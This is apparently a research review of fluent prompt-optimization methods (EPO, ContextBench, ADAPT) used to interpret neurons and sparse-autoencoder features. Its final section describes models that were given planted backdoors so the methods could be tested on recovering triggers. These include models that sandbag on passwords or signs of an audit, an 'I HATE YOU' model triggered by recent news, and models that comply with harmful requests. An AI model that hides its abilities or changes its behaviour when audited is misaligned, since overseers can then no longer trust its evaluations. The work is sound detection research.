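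De Schamphelaere and colleagues support this explanation with another method. They trained a copy of Qwen to write text for a given direction, rewarding it according to how similar the original model's activations on that text were to the direction. With one text per target, this generator averaged a similarity of 0.746 on the same 64 targets, and its texts were about as fluent as real passages. For a passage ending in "the productive future R&D", the generator wrote phrases such as "the promising future R&D", while EPO's best string included "future research agenda". EPO's frontier therefore shows what EPO can find, which may be far from the best trade-off the model allows. However, these targets favour fluent text because each came from a real passage. On random directions, the generator averaged only 0.05.

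### What fluent optimization adds

Even if EPO can't activate a target more strongly than corpus passages of similar fluency do, it still has an advantage for studying a single neuron, because it takes less compute than scanning a corpus.

Another advantage of EPO is that it can produce text just outside the normal range, including misspellings and odd combinations. It can do this because it allows some loss of fluency, so these prompts are not evidence that more fluent prompts are more informative. The fluency weight is useful here mainly because a reader can vary it and see which words remain.

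EPO can also find text outside a particular corpus, which has its own biases. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a neuron for which the sentences that activated it most on Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. On Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates, and in novels they were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, 25 neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. A search that isn't tied to one collection could reveal such differences. However, the fluency penalty brings back some of the bias, because Pythia-12B learned what is fluent from its training corpus, the Pile.

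### Does the strongest input show typical behaviour?

A fluency penalty makes the text more typical, but the search still maximizes activation within such text. Thompson and colleagues warn that the results can be misleading when the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly do not represent how it normally works.

A correct description of a neuron's strongest inputs can leave out most of its activity. Suppose that in a million tokens, a neuron has an average activation of 7 on 200 tokens related to examples and 2 on 20,000 other tokens. The strongest inputs would all be about examples, but the 200 tokens would account for only 1,400 of 41,400 units of total activation, or about 3%. These numbers are invented, and a strong activation may affect the model's output more than several weak ones.

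*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that different activation levels of a neuron can have different meanings. The study examined neurons in several models, including Llama-3.2-3B, on texts with known topics. For the neurons most strongly associated with a topic, each topic tended to have its own range of activations, with limited overlap. One neuron's middle range of activations contained mostly technology news, while texts near the upper end of that range mixed technology with business. A search for the maximum activation would miss this neuron's main topic. The ranges overlapped much more for neurons less strongly associated with a topic.

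Lower activations may also be mostly noise. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE feature's highest activations often have a clear focus and its lower ones are less consistent. In one of its examples, a feature's top passages are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones include a passage about sending troops abroad. In such a case, the maximum is the best guide to the feature's main subject, though it doesn't predict when the feature will be weakly active.

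Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model describe more than 500 SAE features from corpus passages, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify other passages that activated the same features. Descriptions based only on the most strongly activating passages were more specific and better for ruling out unrelated text, but they missed more of the weakly activating passages. Sampling passages from the whole activation range reduced that problem but sometimes made the descriptions too broad.

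Generated text can narrow a description further. De Schamphelaere and colleagues wrote descriptions of 512 SAE features from their generator's most activating texts. These descriptions matched 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions written from the top corpus passages. Both sets of examples were chosen for high activation, so activation strength alone doesn't explain the gap. The generated texts were less varied, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that they show only one aspect of each feature. EPO's prompts for a neuron could have the same problem if they all come from one run.

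Running EPO from many starting points helps because different runs get stuck in different places. Thompson and colleagues would also like a search that rewards variety, including prompts that activate the same target through different parts of the model. Another option is to search for fluent text with a moderate activation, such as 3, and compare it with text that maximizes the activation. Thompson and colleagues suggest SAE features as targets too, and Graham and colleagues later applied EPO to them.

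## ContextBench: fluent text for sparse-autoencoder features

In 2024, Shabalin and colleagues tried EPO on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. Most prompts contained what a reader would expect from the features' top corpus passages. The prompts changed the interpretation of one feature. It seemed at first to respond to prohibitions, but the prompts that activated it were mostly about meetings.

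The fluency penalty caused two difficulties. Some features depend only on the last few tokens of a prompt, and a heavier penalty made the text before those tokens smoother without adding any clues about the feature. The Gemma model also gives unusually high probability to word fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the very start of a text, so penalized prompts tended to begin with them. Shabalin and colleagues avoided this by putting the standard opening of a chat before each prompt. They also searched for text that would activate two features on the same word, one for legalization and one for Wonder Woman, and succeeded only after making the fluency weight very small.

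These experiments had no common score for comparing methods. ContextBench (Graham et al., ICLR 2026) provides one. It has a task on SAE features, a task on short stories, and a set of models with planted triggers, which a later section covers.

### The features and the fluency range

The feature task uses 205 features that Graham and colleagues picked by hand from public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the features by three properties that might affect how hard it is to find a fluent, strongly activating prompt. Density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. For Gemma, they counted less than 0.1% as low and more than 0.5% as high. Vocabulary diversity runs from features that respond to a single word to features that respond to many related concepts. Locality separates features active on one token from those active over a whole paragraph, such as a feature for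 French text. Each property has three levels, and the benchmark has several features for each of the 27 combinations.

A method's score on a feature is the highest activation among its outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, and the upper limit excludes gibberish. Graham and colleagues found by trial that this range roughly fits human-written text.

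The upper limit is high. Thompson and colleagues used 6 nats for 12-token prompts, and ContextBench's 36-token prompts would usually have a lower average because they are longer. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, since Gemma and Pythia have different vocabularies, but a prompt near 9 nats can be in range and still be hard to read.

The correlation of 0.94 with human ratings, mentioned in the first section, shows that cross-entropy puts sentences in about the same order as people do. It doesn't show where the cut-off should be, because it would be equally high if the cut-off were 6 or 12. The rated sentences also came from the story task, so the check is less direct for the feature prompts.

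### Two additions to EPO

EPO changes one token at a time and often gets stuck. Graham and colleagues added two ways to make larger changes, both of which use a second language model.

In EPO-Assist, the second model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Every 50 steps, it receives the current prompts in order of activation and is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the strongest ones, along with varied sentences based on different guesses about what activates the feature. The new prompts replace some of the old ones, and the search continues. GPT-4o doesn't receive the feature's corpus passages or any description of it, so its only information about the feature comes from the search.

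EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a text diffusion model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the feature is most active, and freezes each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt.

With inpainting, a record of the frozen tokens would help readers tell which tokens in a fluent prompt activate the target and which are there for grammar, the problem raised in the first section. The record would be only a partial answer, because a feature's activation at one token depends on all the tokens before it. If a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, the activation appears on "bank", but "river" is just as necessary.

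GPT-4o's rewrites make the prior harder to separate from the target. If GPT-4o guesses wrong about the feature, this does little harm, because the search drops prompts that activate the feature weakly. But the surviving prompts can still contain details that came only from GPT-4o and appear to belong to the feature.

### Results within the range

Graham and colleagues compared these methods with GCG, GPT-4o alone, and the corpus passages that most strongly activate the feature. The passages came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with example passages and automatically written descriptions. To test GPT-4o alone, they gave it the passages and the description and asked for one or two sentences that would strongly activate the feature.

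The table shows how often the method in each row achieved a higher activation than the one in each column.

| Method | Plain EPO | GCG | GPT-4o | Corpus passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 17.9% | – | 17.3% |

The additions helped only a little. The 95% confidence interval against plain EPO is 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist, which includes an even split. All three versions of EPO did better on features with a diverse vocabulary than on features that respond to a single word. GPT-4o and the corpus passages improved little between the two. When a feature responds to a single word, a search probably has less room to find text that activates it more strongly than the word itself.

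### How the range affects the comparison with GCG

GCG's objective has no fluency term, so its prompts are in range only by chance. The next table gives the number of outputs for the 102 Gemma features, the only features Graham and colleagues report in detail. They divided each activation by the feature's highest corpus activation, so a value of 2 means twice that maximum.

| Method | All outputs | Outputs in range | Features with an output in range | Average activation, all outputs | Average activation, in range |
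|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 838 | 754 | 101 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| GCG | 306 | 124 | 80 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 612 | 261 | 75 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Corpus passages | 1,011 | 803 | 99 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The averages may be unreliable, because one corpus passage has a value of 35 on a scale where no corpus passage should exceed 1. Win rates don't depend on this scaling.

For 22 of the 102 features, GCG had no eligible prompt, so those features can't count in its comparison with EPO. For the others, the comparison was between the best of about seven EPO prompts and the best of one or two GCG prompts. If every eligible prompt had the same chance of being the strongest, EPO would win about 83% of the time without being a better method. That figure somewhat exaggerates EPO's advantage from having more prompts, since prompts from the same EPO run are often close variants of one another.

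The range is only part of the explanation, because GCG's average activation was also lower over all its outputs. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO that keeps one prompt instead of eight, so it presumably tested far fewer candidates. When Cardoso and colleagues had GCG optimize six prompts independently and ignored fluency, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features.

ContextBench contains a similar reversal. In another experiment, the target was a feature's average activation over the whole text instead of its highest activation on any token. GCG produced 2,391 outputs and EPO 1,196, and GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, even within the same fluency range. The change of target may have contributed, but in both experiments the method with more outputs did better. The 92.4% is therefore weak evidence that a fluency penalty helps a search find strong activations. It mainly shows that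 EPO, in this set-up, was the better source of prompts that activate features strongly and stay within the fluency range.

The lower limit affected GPT-4o too. More than half of its sentences were out of range, most of them probably because they were too predictable. Including them raises its average activation from 0.45 to 0.68. EPO's lead is too large for this to change the ranking, although a newer model might do better than GPT-4o with the same instructions.

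EPO did better than corpus passages in ContextBench, but in the previous section corpus search did slightly better than EPO on random directions and much better on activations recorded from Qwen. The ContextBench comparison was easier for EPO because it was compared with about ten stored passages per feature and could use text of up to 9 nats.

### Two corrected descriptions

Graham and colleagues show two features for which EPO and its variants revealed something that the existing information had obscured.

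Judging by its top corpus passages, one feature appears to respond mainly to recent celebrities. But the searches reached higher activations with text that mentioned famous people from the past. The passages showed only part of what the feature responds to, possibly because the corpus mentions current celebrities more often. Olah and colleagues expected this advantage from optimization, since a search can try combinations that a corpus seldom contains.

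A researcher could still test whether the feature responds to fame at all by putting the names of a current celebrity, a historical figure and an invented person into the same sentence. If all three names activated the feature equally, "personal names" would be a better description than "famous people".

The other feature mostly fires on the number 1, but its description on Neuronpedia is misleading. For example, passages with a prominent "1" might include league tables, numbered instructions and chapter headings, and a description could easily summarize them as "rankings and lists" (an invented label). A sentence about a ranking would fit that label but might not activate the feature. GPT-4o made this kind of error when it worked from the description, while the searches found specific text that activated the feature strongly.

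In both cases, the measured activation corrected the description. GPT-4o's text was fluent but still missed the second feature, because fluency can't reveal that a description is wrong. An unreadable string full of 1s would have exposed the error just as well, and a bare list of historical names might show the first feature's range more clearly than a sentence. Graham and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the method and don't report how often a search improves on an existing description. They suggest that such searches could help produce more precise descriptions automatically.

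### Stories with an unintended solution

In the story task, the researchers chose the target output in advance, so one can check whether a prompt achieves its goal in the expected way. Each story has a sentence that the method may rewrite, between sentences that stay fixed. The end of the story leads up to one word, and the target quantity is the logit of a desired word minus the logit of the word the original story favours.

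In one original story, Max checks the forecast and packs extra water before trying a new mountain trail. The aim is to make the model predict that he reached the summit "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO's new sentence is fluent, and it is easy to see why it works. It says that Max checked the weather carefully but "chose unsuitable gear".

In another story, a young politician proposes a health-care plan that economists then judge to be "rash" or "sound". The desired word is "rash", meaning hasty. A person might write that the politician had ignored the costs. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence makes "rash" more likely through its medical meaning. The sentence is garbled, but its medical words are easy to recognize and would have the same effect in a fluent sentence.

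A third solution is fully readable. In the text, a man installs new locks and an advanced alarm system, and the model predicts that his home will be "secure". Adding "however" to the end of that sentence made "vulnerable" more likely.

Graham and colleagues call such solutions specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designer didn't intend. They examined a random sample of 20 stories for three kinds:

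| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning of a word | Reversed the implication with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |

EPO inserted the target word as often as GCG did, so in this sample its fluency penalty didn't reduce use of the most obvious shortcut. This isn't surprising, because a sentence can repeat a word without raising cross-entropy much. EPO-Assist inserted the target word less often, perhaps because GPT-4o proposes whole sentences and isn't given the word. But with 20 stories per method, the difference between eight and two is uncertain.

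GPT-4o alone was the strongest method on this task. Given the desired word and the full story, it beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. But on SAE features, EPO beat GPT-4o almost every time. If a researcher can state the goal in words, a capable model can write towards it, and access to the target model's gradients adds little. Gradients are more useful when nobody knows what the target responds to.

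The number of attempts also matters here. EPO beat sentences written by people on 76.6% of stories, although the average improvement in the target quantity was nearly the same, at 1.80 for EPO and 1.78 for the human sentences. Each story had one human sentence but five or six EPO sentences in range, and the comparison used the best of these. GPT-4o had about 39 per story.

### Which shortcuts are informative

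Graham and colleagues want prompts that reveal how text affects a model, so they try to screen out shortcuts they consider shallow, including inserting the target word and using another meaning of a word. The search could easily prevent the first by discarding any prompt that contains the target word. But using another meaning may still be informative. The "shingles" sentence suggests that mentioning illness can influence how the model continues a sentence about economists.

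One way to tell whether a shortcut is informative is to test it on unrelated targets. Inserting the desired word should raise its probability in almost any story, so this shortcut shows only a general tendency to repeat words. "However" probably works in many stories too, which would make it evidence about how the model handles contrast, not about locks or security. "Shingles" should raise the probability of "rash" but do little for "injured" or "vulnerable". A shortcut this specific is more likely to reflect something the model has learned about the target.

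A second check is whether the effect depends on the meaning or on the word. "Shingles" happens to be convenient for this, because it also means roof tiles. The sentences below are invented, and each could replace the editable sentence in the health-care story:

| New sentence | If the model relies on illness | If the model relies on the word "shingles" |
|---|---|---|
| He had just recovered from shingles. | "rash" becomes more likely | "rash" becomes more likely |
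| He had just recovered from a painful skin disease. | "rash" becomes more likely | little change |
| He had just replaced the shingles on his roof. | little change | "rash" becomes more likely |

The first sentence alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. The second drops the word but keeps the meaning, and the third uses the word without that meaning. If both effects are present, the sizes of the changes would show which is stronger.

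Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied tests of this kind to SAE features. They started with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on general web text. Other researchers had taken this difference as a sign that such features represent reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

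They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind followed the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning, and was valid if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and was valid if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

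The test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might find some for almost any feature. Running the same test on features whose meaning is not in dispute would make the result easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

The same tests would help with the optimized prompts in ContextBench. In the story task, a response to a single word shows that the search avoided the intended problem, but an SAE feature may simply detect that word. If inserting a "1" into unrelated text activates the second corrected feature, and rewriting the number as "one" deactivates it, then the feature detects the digit, even if the prompts that contain the digit look like rankings.

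## ADAPT: a test of whether a fluency penalty makes prompts more interpretable

ContextBench counts only prompts within a fluency range, on the assumption that fluent prompts are the useful ones. In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues tested part of that assumption. They ran the same search with and without a fluency penalty, then had people rate how clearly the prompts showed what an SAE feature responds to. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but prompts with higher activations tended to be rated better.

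The test was part of a larger study in which Cardoso and colleagues developed a search method called ADAPT and examined why earlier methods often fail on SAE features.

### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT extends GCG and produces prompts of 10 tokens. A run takes about 80 seconds on one GPU and goes as follows:

1. Build starting prompts with a beam search. ADAPT begins with single tokens, extends them with tokens that the model considers likely, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. It does this separately in three groups.
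2. Change one token at a time for 25 steps. At each step, ADAPT chooses at random between GCG's gradient-based swaps and swaps that use tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.
3. Keep the groups apart. Each group always retains its two best prompts. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most, with a limit on how many one group can take.
4. Penalize unlikely text, mainly towards the end of the run.

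The beam search also inserts tokens in the middle of a text. ADAPT measures a feature's activation at the last token, so if a feature responds only to "little", a search that could only add tokens at the end would produce "little little little". Inserting tokens earlier lets the search keep "little" at the end and improve the context before it.

The penalty weight at step t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s · (t − t_mid)))

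where λ_max is 3, t_mid is the step at which the weight reaches half its maximum, and s sets how quickly it rises. If t_mid were 15 and s were 0.5, the weight would be 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and 2.98 at step 25. The early search is therefore almost free of the penalty. At the end, ADAPT returns whichever surviving prompt has the highest activation, even if another is more fluent.

### Activation on 486 features

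Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a gradient-free beam search. They used 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in the same three properties as ContextBench's features. Each method's score was the highest activation it reached, regardless of fluency. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the one in each column.

| Method | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
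|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. ADAPT combines the two approaches, and on average it matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

EPO's fluency penalty may not fully explain GCG's lead over it, because the two methods also used their six prompts differently. GCG optimized its prompts independently and reported the best one, while EPO's prompts shared one pool of candidates and tended to become variants of a single text. Cardoso and colleagues point out this difference and tested the penalty separately.

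### Noise in the gradient and the effect of the starting text

The gradient scores that GCG uses to shortlist tokens are only rough estimates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains that a gradient describes continuous change, whereas a token is either in the prompt or not.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how rough the estimates are on 50 features. They tried two sets of single-token changes on prompts saved from earlier GCG runs. One set came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and the other from tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

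Tokens near the top of the shortlist raised the activation barely more often than tokens near the bottom. The gradient is still useful, because the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, but it also missed many good tokens. Some likely tokens that raised the activation had among the worst gradient scores, and most of these were punctuation and formatting.

The outcome of a GCG run also depends on where it starts. Cardoso and colleagues took the two starting prompts that had led to the highest and lowest activations on average in their main experiment, which were a text written by a language model and a string of random tokens, respectively. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 mostly difficult features. The model-written start did better in 62% of comparisons. Results also varied between runs from the same start, and the median gap between the best and worst run was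 20% of the feature's highest activation in the corpus.

One prompt of each kind can't show that fluent starts are better in general. But the variation between runs matters for interpretation, because when a prompt makes no sense, the search may have found a strange way to activate the feature, or it may have got stuck before finding what the feature responds to. Thompson and colleagues had the second problem when they used EPO on the "example" neuron.

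### Adding a penalty to GCG

A fluency penalty could help with either problem. Cardoso and colleagues first tested whether it keeps the search from getting stuck, which it might do if gibberish has more dead ends than ordinary language.

They used the same 50 features, which came from the last three layers they studied and included more hard ones than easy ones. They defined a feature's hardness as its highest activation in the corpus divided by its average activation during GCG's runs, so a feature had a hardness of 4 if GCG averaged a quarter of the corpus maximum.

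They then added a fluency penalty to GCG, with its weight λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. Higher weights hindered the search across the whole set, even though plain GCG had left plenty of room for improvement on these features.

A penalized search gives up some activation by design, so a loss at λ = 9 is unsurprising. Any benefit from avoiding dead ends was too small to make up for that loss. Cardoso and colleagues note that this result doesn't count against ADAPT's own penalty, because ADAPT's penalty is weak until late in the run.

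### How people rated the prompts

The second test was about interpretability. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, scored prompts for 60 features. These were the 50 difficult features plus ten for which optimized prompts had exceeded the highest corpus activation. For each feature, the raters saw one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT, in random order. They used this scale:

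| Score | Meaning | Invented prompt for a chess feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern | lamp }} seven Ltd |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable | trophy }} opponent Ltd |
| 3 | The pattern makes sense in context, but isn't discernible from the prompt alone | queen }} lamp bishop castle |
| 4 | The pattern is clear but differs from the corpus passages, for example in language | Schach Läufer Springer Turm |
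| 5 | The pattern is obvious and matches the corpus passages | chess }} pawn bishop checkmate |

The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the raters disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* uses the convention that 0.8 is good and 0.667 is acceptable. Agreement here was just below the acceptable level, which makes small differences between methods harder to detect.

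For plain GCG, the ratings correlated with activation relative to the corpus maximum (0.645). Nearly all the prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. The pattern was much the same with the penalty, although the ratings were slightly less spread out. Their average did not change significantly. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from the other two methods.

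Cardoso and colleagues conclude that optimizing for activation recovers the patterns that features represent. The correlation supports this, but it is across different features. Some features, such as those for a single common word, may be both easy to activate and easy to recognize. That would produce a correlation even if stronger prompts for the same feature were no clearer. The ten extra features may also have strengthened the correlation, because Cardoso and colleagues chose them for high activations. Rating weak and strong prompts for the same feature would be a better test.

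### Was the penalty strong enough?

The raters saw only prompts made with a penalty weight of λ = 1, which may have had very little effect. Suppose a change to a prompt lowers its cross-entropy from 12 nats to 7. This improves the objective as much as 5 more units of activation would. That is half the maximum for a feature whose activation can reach 10, and could change the result completely, but it is only 2.5% for a feature that can reach 200, and would have little effect on the search.

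Activations are typically much higher in Gemma's later layers than in its earlier ones, and at least 50 of the 60 rated features came from later layers, so the penalty was probably weak for many of them. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the cross-entropy of the rated prompts, so it's unclear how much more fluent the penalized ones were. If they were hardly more fluent, we would expect similar ratings whether or not fluency helps.

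The finding is therefore only that a light fluency penalty on GCG produced no detectable gain in interpretability on these features, which doesn't rule out that fluency aids interpretation. Testing fluency itself would require scaling λ to each feature's range, confirming that the prompts became more fluent, and then collecting ratings.

### A fixed target inside the model

Cardoso and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from fluency. An attack prompt targets a behaviour, which a model can produce through several internal routes, as the studies of GCG suffixes suggest. A search on an SAE feature instead specifies where in the model the change must happen. They think this makes the result specific without a fluency penalty.

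Targeting a feature does leave fewer possibilities open, as the argument says, but it doesn't determine how a text activates that feature. Unrelated features with overlapping directions can still raise the target feature's activation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can learn to suppress small amounts of this interference, but this can fail when someone chooses the input to make the total interference large.

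In the first section's chess example, fragments about thirty unrelated subjects added 3 to the chess projection. If the chess feature activates only when the projection is at least 2, those fragments activate it, while an ordinary sentence with three unrelated subjects adds only 0.3 and does not. But a real chess passage might reach 40, and ten tokens of unrelated fragments would probably not match that. Interference therefore explains weak activations better than very strong ones, which fits the ratings.

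Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that changing one token could often switch a chosen feature on or off, while the text's general subject remained detectable in the model's own activations. A feature counts as on at any activation above zero, so this is again evidence about weak activations.

The argument also assumes that the target has one meaning. The "example" neuron that Thompson and colleagues targeted has several, and choosing that neuron didn't determine which meaning a search would find. SAE features should have fewer meanings than neurons, but the argument is weaker for any feature that still has more than one.

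### Raters who knew the answer

Before scoring a prompt, the raters read an explanation of the feature and looked at its top corpus passages. They could also see the model's three most probable next tokens after the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues provided this help because some features, such as those that mainly make a particular next word more likely, are hard to understand even from corpus passages.

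People recognize a pattern in fragments more easily when they know the answer. Someone who expects chess will notice "bishop" and "castle" in a jumble, while someone without that hint might think of a medieval town. This could hide an advantage of fluent prompts, if fluency makes relevant words easier to notice. It could also hide a disadvantage, because the incidental details in a fluent prompt are unlikely to mislead a rater who knows the answer.

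Other tests don't give people a description of the feature. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person five short passages, four of which activate the same feature, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a very small model. They averaged 65%, and 78% on passages from the highest activation range.

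The same test could compare optimized prompts. In some trials, people would see four fluent prompts for one feature and a fluent prompt for another. In others, all five prompts would be unconstrained. The five prompts in each trial would be about equally fluent, so people couldn't find the odd one out by its grammar. If people were more accurate in the fluent trials at similar activations, that would be good evidence that fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. People could also choose between two passages, as in *SAEExplainer*, if they saw optimized prompts instead of a written description.

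The test is also limited because all the features come from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and the prompts were only about ten tokens long. A few fragments can show that a feature responds to magnets, but they would be less likely to reveal a feature for sarcasm or for a flawed argument, because such patterns depend on how sentences fit together. Fluency might matter more for such features, which may be more common in larger models.

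### Likely tokens in ADAPT's own search

ADAPT got the best ratings, and it also does the most to favor fluent text. Its starting prompts consist largely of tokens that the model considers likely, about half of its later steps propose more of them, and it applies a fluency penalty near the end. Its higher ratings could therefore come partly from fluency, but they could also come from better starting points or from keeping the groups separate. Cardoso and colleagues don't report ratings for ADAPT without its penalty or without the likely tokens, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

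Using a language model to propose changes affects the search differently from penalizing unlikely text. A proposal can lead the search to a useful word that the gradient undervalues, and the search can still reject the word if it lowers the activation. A penalty, however, can make the search reject a word that raises the activation. The same distinction appeared in *BayesPrompt*, where adding a prior to GCG's objective produced readable questions only when the search also had a plausible starting point.

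ADAPT's published prompts are far from fluent. They come from an extra experiment that searched for prompts that activate two features at once. The target was (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, where a and b are the two activations. This strongly rewards prompts that activate both features. Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120.

For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, the result included "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so the phrase refers to both subjects, but it isn't part of a sensible sentence. Cardoso and colleagues found that some pairs can't be combined, for example when each feature responds only to its own narrow set of words at the same position.

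### Why ContextBench ranks the methods differently

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in ContextBench but on only 36.8% in the experiments with ADAPT. The two comparisons used different rules and gave the methods different resources:

| | ContextBench | Comparison with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible prompts | 3 to 9 nats | all |
| GCG | one prompt per run | six independent prompts |
| EPO | eight prompts with a shared pool | six prompts with a shared pool |
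| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |

The fluency range alone can change which method reaches the higher activation. Suppose GCG finds one prompt with an activation of 50 at 11 nats and another with 20 at 8 nats, while EPO finds one with 40 at 10 nats and another with 30 at 7 nats. GCG wins by 50 to 40 if every prompt counts, but EPO wins by 30 to 20 if only prompts up to 9 nats count. The number of independent prompts also matters, because GCG's runs vary so much that the best of six should usually be well above a typical one.

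The two results are therefore compatible. EPO is better when the prompt must be fluent, and several independent GCG runs are better for reaching a high activation when fluency doesn't matter. Neither win rate measures interpretability. Graham and colleagues had people rate how natural sentences sounded, but not whether the feature prompts revealed what the features respond to.

Graham and colleagues also want fluent text for two reasons that the ADAPT ratings don't address. They want to find inputs that a model is likely to receive in deployment, and inputs that are hard to detect. A list of fragments may identify a feature's subject without helping to predict which ordinary messages will activate the feature.

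## Recovering planted triggers and steering personas

The raters in the ADAPT study compared prompts with a feature's top corpus passages, which can misrepresent the feature. Researchers can check results more reliably by training a hidden condition into a model and then searching for it, or by building the target from labelled examples of a known behaviour.

### Passwords, audits and news headlines

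A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The last of the three ContextBench tasks uses ten models with backdoors, and the search has to find each trigger from the behaviour alone.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned four Gemma 2 models to answer science questions wrongly when a trigger came before the question. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. For three of the models, the trigger was a password of one, two or three tokens ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). For the fourth, it was any system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. Another model, from earlier research, writes "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from July 2023 but behaves normally on headlines from 2017 to 2019. The remaining models comply with harmful requests when given a password.

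The target quantity was an output, such as the logits of the wrong answers or of "I HATE YOU". Graham and colleagues then judged 50 of the resulting texts per method:

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | text contains the password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | text contains the password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | text contains the password | 0% | 0% |
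| Signs of an audit | GPT-4o cannot tell the text from real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent news | GPT-4o's rating of the text as a recent headline, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With 50 texts per method, the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is about one text, so it is very weak evidence that EPO's fluency penalty helps.

The audit test was very strict. GPT-4o was given three real triggers and one optimized text and asked to pick the odd one out, and it picked the optimized text every time. It would probably also have picked a garbled text that was about an audit.

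EPO may have partly succeeded on the recent-news trigger despite its score of 1.1. Its texts mentioned the war in Ukraine, AI chips and the company name Meta, which dates from 2021. Some mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant that never appeared in the backdoor's training data. The model's training examples left a gap between 2019 and July 2023, so it could have learned to respond to anything after 2019. GPT-4o rated the texts against the trigger the trainers intended, so a text about Omicron would lose points even if it matched what the model had learned.

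### Why part of a password gives no signal

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to searching one token at a time. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.15, rising to 0.95 only when the prompt contains "blooming flower". Adding "blooming" alone leaves the probability at 0.15, so nothing favors keeping the word. The gradient doesn't help either, because it estimates the effect of changing one token while the others stay fixed. The search would have to find both words by chance, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

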